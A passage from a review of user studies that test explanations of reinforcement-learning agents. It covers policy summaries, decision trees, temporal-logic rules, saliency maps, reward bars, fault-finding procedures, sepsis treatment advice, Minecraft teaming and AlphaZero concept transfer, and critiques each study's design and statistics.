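A neural network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree compares these with thresholds rather than testing for ghosts or pellets. In one worked example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is below 1.97 and feature 11 is below 20.08, so the agent takes action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow this path without learning anything about how the agent plays. The ReShap team acknowledges that the features lack explicit meaning and wants to fix this in future work.

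The study also had no control condition in which participants saw the game states without the tree or with a different kind of explanation, so its results cannot show whether the tree helped. The results appear only in charts, and the text gives no overall accuracy. Readers would struggle to check the answers, because the published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the published tree begins by testing feature 13. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, so a participant with a perfect score would still mispredict the original agent wherever the tree's action differs from the agent's.

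### Formal rules that people find hard to check

People need a readable description for much more than following one path. A safety officer, for example, wants to know whether the delivery robot's rules prevent accidents in every situation. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can answer this kind of question.

Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a notation for rules about behaviour over time. A rule for the delivery robot could be

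$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}(d > 2)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}(\text{delivered})$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment", $\wedge$ means "and", and $d$ is the distance to the nearest person in metres. During the next 60 seconds, the robot must always stay more than two metres from people and must deliver its parcel at some point. Researchers often call such formulas interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but the authors.

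For their own experiment, they recruited 62 people, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with such formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could obey them. Each person judged 30 cases, with the rules shown as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

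On average, participants got 45% right, which is better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. But the rules guaranteed a win in half the cases, so always choosing that answer would have been right about 50% of the time.

Many participants leaned towards this answer. They were right more often than wrong when the rules were sound, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. In the warehouse example, a person would imagine a safe delivery that obeys the rule above and approve the rule, even though it also lets the robot park in front of the fire door.

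Participants did not do significantly better with the English text or the tree than with the formula, although they preferred the text. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The difficulty therefore seems to lie more in reasoning about everything the rules permit than in reading the symbols. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which people with relevant training judged whether a single run obeyed a formula. Those participants were right more often, but they had more training and only two answers to choose from.

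The experiment did not involve a reinforcement-learning agent, and its participants were new to the task. It is still strong evidence against assuming that people understand a policy just because they can read it. A supervisor may follow a decision tree to the robot's next turn and still miss that the tree allows a collision.

### When the explanation contains the answer

Gyevnar and Towers recommend next-action prediction because it is easy to verify and works in many environments, but they note that it restricts what an explanation may contain. "Turned right because a person was in aisle A" would give away the answer if someone read it before predicting the turn. Even the label "The robot will turn right" would produce perfect scores without teaching people anything. Researchers can avoid this by waiting until after the prediction to show the explanation, as Anderson and colleagues did.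 This puts local explanations at a disadvantage, because people have to apply the reasons for one action to a different situation. The new situations also have to include cases in which a true and a false explanation lead to different predictions, such as one involving a worker without an orange vest.

People can also predict single steps correctly without understanding a long plan. If errors were independent, someone who predicts each step with 68% accuracy would get five in a row right about 15% of the time. Gyevnar and Towers note that an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal, and that explanations of single actions may reveal little about its larger reasoning. They suggest asking participants to predict several actions in advance, or the action the agent rates worst. Researchers can also ask participants to identify the agent's goal, as in *A Comparative User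 Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*.

A prediction test can also underrate a person's understanding. A supervisor who knows that the robot weighs time against safety might still predict the wrong turn at the warehouse junction, because the two options have almost the same value. A test that counts every error equally would penalise her as much as someone who expected the robot to drive into a person. Researchers could instead weight each error by the expected return that the predicted action would lose, as Bastani and colleagues do for the errors of a surrogate policy.

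## Experiments in which people compare agents and look for faults

A manager choosing between two delivery robots needs to know which works better, what each one prioritizes, and whether either has a dangerous fault, but she doesn't need to predict their every turn. To test whether explanations help with such judgements, researchers train several agents differently and ask participants to identify the differences. The researchers know the correct answers because they controlled the training.

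Researchers can make one agent more skilful by training it for longer, give agents different priorities by changing the reward, or create a flawed agent by hiding part of its input. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* uses the same design with agents that pursue different goals. Guessing is right half the time when participants choose between two agents, and a third of the time when they can also answer that there is no difference.

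The number of agents matters as well as the number of participants. Three agents form only three pairs. Adding participants makes the result for those pairs more certain, but it can't show that people would do as well when comparing other agents.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Most of these experiments use policy summaries. HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by $I(s)$, the gap between the agent's best and worst action values. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, let an agent play 50 games and kept a list of five states. When the agent reached a state with a higher $I(s)$ than the lowest on the list, the new state replaced the lowest one. The program saved a clip of 40 steps around each state, including ten steps after it, and skipped the next 50 steps so that clips would not overlap.

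Because the highest-scoring states are often nearly identical, Amir and Amir made a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares a new state only with the most similar state on the list. Suppose the delivery robot's summary has room for two clips, and the robot meets four situations. If it misses the lift, it loses 30 seconds, or 3 points.

| Situation | $I(s)$ | HIGHLIGHTS list afterwards | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV list afterwards |
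|---|---|---|---|
| Lift door about to close | 3 | Lift | Lift |
| Person steps out in aisle C | 47 | Lift, aisle C | Lift, aisle C |
| Person steps out in aisle A | 49.5 | Aisle C, aisle A | Lift, aisle A |
| Junction | 0.25 | Aisle C, aisle A | Lift, aisle A |

HIGHLIGHTS ends up with two near misses. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaces one near miss with the other and keeps the lift. Neither keeps the junction. The order also matters. If both near misses had come first, they would have filled the list, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would have rejected the lift because its score of 3 is lower than either of theirs.

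Amir and Amir warn that their formula makes less sense when an agent has many possible actions, because the worst one may be an action it would never consider. Later studies changed the formula. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the average action value instead of the lowest, and *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) subtracts the second-highest. The choice can change which clips people see. In the near miss from the first section, driving on is worth −41 points and waiting is worth 8.5. Suppose turning to either side is worth 8.4. In another situation, people stand on three sides, so every action except waiting is worth −41.

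| Subtracted from the best action value | One person ahead, both sides free | People on three sides |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Average value | 12.4 | 37.1 |
| Second-highest value | 0.1 | 49.5 |

Using the second-highest value would probably leave the first situation out of the summary, because the robot has three almost equally good ways to avoid the person. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises a different problem. In Pac-Man, the original formula picked states right next to food or close to a ghost, which are not necessarily the states a player should aim for.

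### HIGHLIGHTS against other clips

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

In the first experiment, 40 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged all three pairs of agents with each of three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, randomly chosen clips, and the first clips from the agent's play. In the second, 48 people judged agents from HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. Amir and Amir show the shares of correct choices only in charts, but they also report odds ratios. The last column of the table converts each ratio into the share of correct choices with the better summary,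 assuming people were right 60% of the time with the weaker one.

| Comparison | People | Odds ratio | 60% correct would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 40 | 12.09 | 95% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 | 78% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, repeated | 48 | 3.06 | 82% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 | 89% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 | 86% |

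All five differences were statistically significant. The p-value for the second row, 0.001, looks like a misprint, since the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.008. The second experiment found the same advantage, though. Diversity helped only with the hardest pair, for which participants often mentioned a clip of the ghosts catching the weaker agent.

HIGHLIGHTS had a large advantage over first clips mainly because those clips were misleading, especially when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest pair. The strongest agent seemed to take more risks early in the game, and some participants expected it to die soon. Random clips are a fairer comparison, and HIGHLIGHTS beat them in both experiments. Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, for example in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

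### Critical states and when to take over

A supervisor may also have to decide when to take control of a robot. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues tested whether it helps to see how an agent behaves in its critical states, where its best action is much better than its average one. A person can then notice that the agent does the wrong thing, treats a harmless situation as critical, or fails to treat a dangerous one as critical.

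The first experiment tested these errors separately. It used five hand-made sets of critical states from the game Pong, one correct and four with a single error each. A control group read only that the agent won 95% of its games. The 72 participants, about 12 per group, rated their trust in the agent and decided in six scenes whether to take control from it.

Participants noticed wrong actions, and those who saw one rated the agent significantly lower on all three trust questions than those who saw the correct set of critical states (p < 0.0001). Missing or unnecessary critical states made no significant difference to the ratings. People who saw these errors may have taken control more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Even after seeing the correct set, almost half took control in a scene the agent could handle.

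The weak response to missing states is worrying because a robot with a blind spot will leave it out of its summary. Suppose the robot fails to recognise people in grey jackets. When someone in a grey jacket steps out in front of it, it values driving on at 9 points, waiting at 8.5 and turning at 8.4. The importance score is 0.6 instead of 49.5, so the summary omits the scene the supervisor most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states people consider important.

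In their main experiment, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues used two driving agents. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once every 700 steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. The weaker agent also failed in some simple traffic scenes that the stronger one could handle. Sixty people saw both agents, either in ten critical states each, in random states or in a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they were to take control in various scenes, seven of them critical.

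Only the participants who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the weaker agent than from the stronger one (p = 0.001). They also rated the stronger agent higher, but this difference was not significant. The test has no chance level because participants rated their willingness to intervene on a five-point scale rather than choosing a correct answer.

This is good evidence that seeing critical states can help people notice a small difference between two agents. But compared with the other groups, people who saw them were less likely to take control of either agent in the critical scenes, and they trusted the weaker agent more, even though it could not handle two of those scenes. An explanation can therefore help people rank two agents correctly and still lead them to trust the worse one too much.

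### Showing where two agents disagree

Two good agents are hard to compare from separate summaries when they behave alike in the most important situations. Two delivery robots might both brake for people, for example, so their summaries would look the same even if they chose different routes. Amitai and Amir addressed this with a method called DISAGREEMENTS, which looks for states in which the two agents would choose different actions.

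One agent, the leader, plays while a program asks the other what it would do. When their answers differ, the program lets the second agent continue alone for a few steps, records the result, and returns to the point of disagreement. The agents later swap roles. Each disagreement gets a score based on where the two paths lead:

$$\left|V(s^{L}) - V(s^{D})\right|$$

Here $s^L$ and $s^D$ are the last states that the leader and the other agent reach, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, after rescaling to a common range. Suppose robot 1 gives its own end state 0.8 and robot 2's end state 0.5, and robot 2 gives the same states 0.7 and 0.6. The totals are 1.5 and 1.1, so the disagreement scores 0.4. If robot 2 instead prefers its own end state and gives the two states 0.5 and 0.8, both totals are 1.3 and the score is zero. The formula therefore gives higher scores to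 situations in which both agents agree that one of them ended up worse off, and it can give low scores to conflicts between their priorities.

To test whether the method reveals how skilled an agent is, Amitai and Amir trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best scored about 110,000 points on average. An agent with less training scored 50,000, and one with poorer perception of oncoming cars scored 55,000. The 74 participants, randomly assigned to DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS, chose which agent they thought was better in each of the three pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

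The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs (p ≤ 0.018). HIGHLIGHTS participants struggled even though the best agent scored about twice as much as the others. Amitai and Amir suspect that a single clip misled participants by showing the best agent's frog jumping back and forth between logs, which made it look indecisive. With only five clips per agent, one odd scene can outweigh the rest. The p-values account for differences between participants, but not for the possibility that another HIGHLIGHTS summary of the same agent would have worked better.

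A second experiment tested whether people could recognise agents' priorities. In a driving simulator, 45 participants compared agents that Amitai and Amir had rewarded for speed, for distance from other cars or for keeping to the right-hand lane. Each person saw both DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS summaries and said which agent showed more of a given trait. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one of the two comparisons (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips showed the distance-keeping agent only in the right-hand lane. On one question in the other comparison, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly.

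The evidence for the method is therefore stronger for judging skill than for judging priorities, which is consistent with how its formula scores disagreements. The method also requires agents that choose from a list of actions. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) identifies this requirement as a limit of the earlier summary methods and instead proposes measuring how far two agents' behaviour diverges.

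### Adding saliency maps or reward bars to a summary

A summary shows what an agent does but not why, so two teams combined summaries with explanations of single actions. Both teams used four groups of participants to measure the effect of each part separately.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, showed people either important or randomly chosen clips of Pac-Man agents, and added saliency maps for half the groups. The important clips improved people's understanding of the agents, but the saliency maps added little. This may be because the maps appeared in moving video, where details are hard to take in, or because they don't show why a marked area mattered.

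In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, displayed as bars. They ran one experiment with a driving simulator (127 participants after screening) and one with Pac-Man (159 after screening). The groups without bars watched short videos, while the groups with bars saw a still image from each video so that they had time to read the numbers.

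Participants compared pairs of possible priorities, such as speed and driving in the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The bars significantly improved the answers in both experiments (p < 0.02 for driving and p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS instead of at random helped only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars was not significantly better overall than showing the bars with random states.

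Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination helped when two priorities were close. They report the share of correct answers for two such cases, an agent that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and an agent that slightly preferred eating blue ghosts to normal pills.

| What participants saw | Speed or lane changes | Ghosts or pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
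| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 55% | 31% |

The bars made most of the difference in the driving case, and the choice of states did in Pac-Man. But the researchers picked out these cases after seeing the results, and the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the 55% figure is 41% to 69%, which includes the 44% for random states with bars. No group did better than guessing for the ghost-hunting agent.

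The test also favoured the bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to name the agent's priorities, and the bars displayed the expected reward from each source. In Pac-Man, the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, the same kind of number that the bars showed. The experiment shows that people can read priorities from a reward display, but not that they would spot a reckless robot sooner.

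Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reviews both experiments along with one on counterfactual explanations. He concludes that explanations built into an agent outperformed those added after training, and that interactive still images worked better than video. These two advantages are hard to separate because the reward bars were built in and came with still images, while the saliency maps were added after training and came with video.

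### Spotting a flawed agent

Good performance can hide an agent's flaws, as it did with the Atari agents described earlier that relied on hints on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students which of two agents had the more robust strategy, one that depended on the hints or one that had learned to play normally. The students judged the agents from ordinary videos and from videos with saliency maps.

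| Answer | Ordinary video | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal agent (correct) | 11 students | 18 students |
| Agent that relied on hints | 15 students | 8 students |
| Can't tell | 5 students | 5 students |

The share of correct answers rose from 35% to 58% after students saw the saliency maps. The maps seem to have helped, but many students still chose the wrong agent. Of the 26 who named an agent after seeing the maps, 18 were right, which is only weak evidence that they did better than guessing (p ≈ 0.08). No separate group saw ordinary videos twice, so some of the improvement could also have come from a second look at the same agents.

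Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested counterfactual images in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Their program changes a Space Invaders screen just enough that the agent would choose a different action. A flawed agent in the study could not see its own ship. If its action depends on the enemies but never on the ship, the ship's position should not matter in the altered images, and a careful viewer could notice this.

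People without expertise in AI were better at identifying the flawed agent with these images than without an explanation. They also did better than people who saw the most similar real screen on which the agent had chosen the other action. This comparison is useful because a real screen is always possible in the game but may differ from the original in many irrelevant ways, while a generated image can isolate the relevant change but may contain errors. Huber later developed another method for generating such images, GANterfactual-RL.

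In both experiments, participants knew where to look because they were given particular agents to judge. An engineer inspecting a single robot has a harder task because she doesn't know whether it has faults, how many it has or when they will appear.

### Reviewing an agent step by step

Researchers at Oregon State University gave people a procedure for using explanations in this harder task. They adapted it from the after-action review, which the US Army uses to learn from exercises. A reviewer states what should happen, observes what the agent does, examines why, and records what she has learned before moving on.

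For the delivery robot, a supervisor would stop the recording before the junction and write down that the robot should turn right. She would then watch it turn left, inspect the explanation and note that it seems to ignore the worker in aisle A. Because she wrote down her answer first, she can't persuade herself afterwards that she had expected the left turn.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) compared people who followed this procedure with people who didn't. All of them knew the kind of game the agent played. Those who followed the procedure found significantly more of the agent's faults, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real. They were more likely to find every one of the faults, and on average almost six times as likely.

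A person can find most of an agent's faults and still report many that aren't real. Suppose a robot has five faults and a supervisor reports ten problems, four of them real. She has found 80% of the faults, but only 40% of her reports are correct. If she reported every turn as a fault, she would find all five, but her reports would be useless. There is no simple chance level for such a search, so researchers need both percentages and a control group.

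The large improvement came from the procedure, and the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations themselves contributed. A researcher could find out by giving some people the procedure without the explanations. A fixed procedure may help mainly by making people look longer and more carefully.

### When researchers plant the fault

In almost all these experiments, the researchers created the differences between the agents, and such differences may be easier to spot than real ones. A robot that has trained ten times as long as another, or that cannot see its own position, is an extreme case. The manager is more likely to compare two competent robots, one of which occasionally makes a mistake near the loading dock. The two driving agents of Huang, Bhatia and colleagues came closest to this situation, with crash rates about 9% apart.

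A planted fault can also be of a kind that the explanation is well suited to reveal. The hints in the Atari screens were a patch of pixels, which is what a saliency map marks. If the fault had been a wrong estimate of enemy speed, the map might have looked normal. Researchers rarely check how widely such results apply. Wells and Bednarz found that only six of 25 papers tried their method on more than one example, and all six stayed within one type of application.

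Participants in a two-agent test usually know that one agent is worse. In practice, most robots may be sound, and many alarms may then be false. Suppose 20 robots in a fleet of 1,000 have a serious fault, and a supervisor recognises 80% of the faulty ones but also suspects 20% of the sound ones. She will flag 16 faulty robots and 196 sound ones, so fewer than 8% of her alarms will be justified.

Artificial differences between agents are not always easy to spot, however. With ordinary videos, more students preferred the agent that relied on hints than the normal one. Sometimes the difference barely shows in the agent's behaviour, which makes the answer key doubtful. In the driving experiments, the researchers took each agent's priorities from its reward. But a delivery robot that loses 50 points for a collision, for example, would appear to prioritise only speed in an empty warehouse, and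 a participant who described what she saw would be marked wrong.

Septon and colleagues ran into this problem with Pac-Man. Normal pills gave the smallest reward, yet an agent trained with the ordinary rewards concentrated on them because the maze contains so many. The researchers therefore watched the agents and examined their action values before deciding what each agent preferred.

A more realistic test would use faults that developers discovered by accident. A robotics company could keep an old version of its software and a record of what later went wrong, then ask engineers who had never worked on it to look for the problem. Some would also receive sound versions, without being told which versions were sound. This would take more preparation than planting a fault, and the company could include only faults that somebody had eventually found.

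## Experiments in which people decide or work with an agent's help

People usually want to understand an agent so that they can do a task better, such as overruling a bad recommendation or sharing work with a robot. Some researchers therefore measure the decision a person makes, the score a team reaches or a skill the person keeps afterwards. These experiments come closest to Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation.

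Gyevnar and Towers call an explanation actionable if it can change what people do. They consider tests of teamwork between people and agents underdeveloped. The simplest measure is how well the team does its task. For example, Puri and colleagues measured how well people solved chess puzzles with the help of saliency maps. Gyevnar and Towers point out that this measure is weak because a team can also do well without an explanation.

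### Separating the explanation from the advice

Suppose the delivery robot's software recommends routes to human porters. Porters choose the better route 60% of the time without help, 75% with a recommendation, and 76% with a recommendation and an explanation. A researcher who compared only the first and last groups would credit the explanation with a gain of 16 percentage points, although 15 of them come from the recommendation. To measure the explanation's effect, she also needs the group that gets only the recommendation.

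*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system learned from the hospital records of 17,083 patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

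Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 patient cases on a computer and chose both doses for the next hour. The first four cases were for practice. In each of the other 12, the doctor saw the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the system's recommendation, or the recommendation and an explanation. Every doctor experienced all four conditions, each with different patients, so Nagendran and colleagues could compare the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

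The table shows how far the doses were, on average, from those chosen by doctors who saw only the patient's data.

| Additional information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| Recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| Recommendation and explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

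These shifts count higher and lower doses alike, so two groups of doctors would differ somewhat even if the extra information had no effect. Comparing the last two rows is more useful. The recommendation clearly influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors took 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 without it, an insignificant difference, so they may have paid the explanation little attention.

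The explanation also did not tell doctors why the system recommended those doses for the group, which is the question they would ask. It listed the five measurements in which the patient was closest to the average of the assigned group, which helps explain only why the system put the patient in that group. Some doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. The result is therefore good evidence against this display but weak evidence against explanations in general.

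On average, doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. These ratings were unrelated to how closely the doctors followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may be a poor way to evaluate explanations. However, a doctor can benefit from an explanation without following the recommendation, for example if it persuades her that the recommendation is wrong.

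### Good and bad advice

Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis, so the experiment measured how much the doctors' decisions changed, not whether they improved. An explanation can improve decisions without changing how often people follow advice. Suppose the porters choose between two routes and half of the recommendations are wrong. If they follow a random half of the recommendations, they will take the better route about half the time. If an explanation helps them follow only the correct recommendations, they will still follow half, but they will take the better route every time.

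| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Follow advice overall | Choose the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Advice and explanation | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

The explanation makes the porters trust correct advice more and wrong advice less. They choose better routes, but the two effects on trust cancel out in the third column.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors respond to bad advice. They built a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians treated six patients, prescribing doses before and after seeing a recommendation. For two of the patients, the recommendation was dangerously high or low. The researchers invented all the recommendations, so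 no reinforcement-learning system took part, but they used four kinds of explanation that such a system could provide:

- how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives, based on action values
- how the doses would change the predicted risk of death
- which of the patient's measurements mattered most
- which past patients had most influenced the recommendation.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out, so about 44 of the 107 they would have stopped were safe. They caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations if asking for a senior colleague's opinion also counts as catching one. This suggests that physicians can recognise extreme doses, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped, because every recommendation came with all four explanations.

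Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, looked for indirect evidence in the same simulated ward. Nineteen physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked. Their gaze rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For each explanation, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference of a quarter that could matter if it is real. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear sign that physicians relied more on explanations when the advice was unsafe, but acknowledged that they had too few participants to rule it out. Gaze is also an imprecise measure, because a physician can look at an explanation without using it, or grasp it at a glance.

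*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured the quality of the decisions. The researchers chose complex cases, in which their AI system performed significantly worse than usual, and asked 228 US critical-care physicians to make six treatment decisions with one of three types of advice. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendations. Those who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose it 42.9% of the time.

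Less prescriptive advice worked worse here, though designers who want doctors to think for themselves might expect the opposite. Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% shows that the physicians improved on the system, but measuring how much the system improved the physicians' decisions would require a comparison with their decisions before or without the advice.

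### Building a house in Minecraft

People who work alongside an agent also have to divide their attention between its explanations and their own work. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in the building game Minecraft in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. A player and a computer-controlled helper had to complete an 89-part house as quickly as possible. The helper could gather materials and make tools, but only the player could build.

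Paleja and colleagues wrote the helper's policy by hand instead of training it with reinforcement learning. The policy consisted of small decision trees with four leaves each, similar to the trees that some reinforcement-learning methods produce. The explanation was either a short phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the full tree with the current path highlighted. In the control condition, players could still see the game from the helper's point of view.

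In a preliminary experiment, 48 people watched the game without playing. Every two minutes the researchers hid the screen and asked them questions about the game. Both explanations helped people understand how the helper made decisions, and the tree helped more than the phrase. Only the tree significantly improved their answers to questions about what the helper would do next.

In the main experiment, 30 other people built the house three times, once with each explanation and once with none, in random order. They believed they were working with three different helpers, but all three ran the same program. This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the helper's abilities, although the helper's actions still varied with what the player did.

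Paleja and colleagues divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices because the times they had taken to build the house alone fell into two clusters. The novices, who all had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, finished significantly faster with the phrase than with the tree or no explanation. The experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the helper's guess about what they were doing as well as the reasons for its own actions.

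The tree had worked best for people who only watched, but it did not make either group of players faster. Choosing a display by a prediction test would therefore have given the novices the wrong one. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading explanations distracted the experts, who already knew roughly what a cooperative helper would do. Players still rated the helper as more intelligent when they were shown the tree.

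The opposite effects on novices and experts need confirmation. The groups were small, and the researchers sorted players into them after seeing the building times. The result for experts only just reached significance (t = 2.09, p ≈ 0.04). Expertise made little difference in the sepsis experiment, where years of clinical experience were almost unrelated to how closely doctors followed the recommendations. But if the Minecraft result is right, an average over all players could hide a benefit to one group and harm to the other.

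### Teaching chess grandmasters

Another way to separate an explanation from advice is to take the agent away before the test. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human.

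AlphaZero's neural network converts each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with weaker sequences it had considered. They then searched for a list of weights, $v$, that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's numbers for the preferred and the weaker sequence. The method favours solutions in which most of the weights are zero. Schut and colleagues treat each $v$ as a concept, which they illustrate with positions where it distinguishes the preferred moves from the weaker ones.

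The researchers filtered out most of these concepts before showing any to the grandmasters. They first tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from the examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because the network's activations from human games could represent them at least as well as its activations from AlphaZero's games.

Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The solutions were sequences of moves with no explanation in words. In one, AlphaZero used its bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

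| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved after seeing only a few examples. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes in this pattern give a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain could still be statistically significant, but it would be much less certain.

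The study had no control group, so it is unclear what caused the improvement. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with only four per concept in each test, those in the later test could have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely with players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas, but they can't rule it out.

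The experiment that taught the weaker version of AlphaZero did include a suitable control. Networks trained on examples of a concept improved more on it than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison would be possible even with four grandmasters. Each could take both tests on six concepts but study the solutions for only three. If scores rose equally on all six, the likely cause would be practice or a general willingness to play strange moves.

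### Explaining a planner and a robot's questions

Two studies from 2026 use similar tests but do not explain a reinforcement-learning agent's policy. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of which goals a planning program could not achieve together. The 131 participants planned a family's afternoon by choosing among 19 goals, each worth a certain number of points. The program could identify which goals conflicted but did not have their point values, so its explanations could not give participants the best plan.

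One group chose questions from a menu and received answers in fixed templates. The other asked questions in their own words or picked suggested ones, and a language model turned the program's results into conversational answers. Out of a possible 27 points, the template group averaged 20.5 and the language-model group 20.8. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to 1.8 points, so any advantage for the language model in this task was probably small. The language-model group still rated the explanations as significantly more helpful.

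Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, which Fouilhé and colleagues interpret as a possible advantage of conversation. The correlation could also arise because more motivated people ask more questions and plan more carefully. The experiment had no group without explanations, because an earlier study had found that explanations of such conflicts helped. It therefore compares two ways of presenting an explanation and doesn't test whether people need one.

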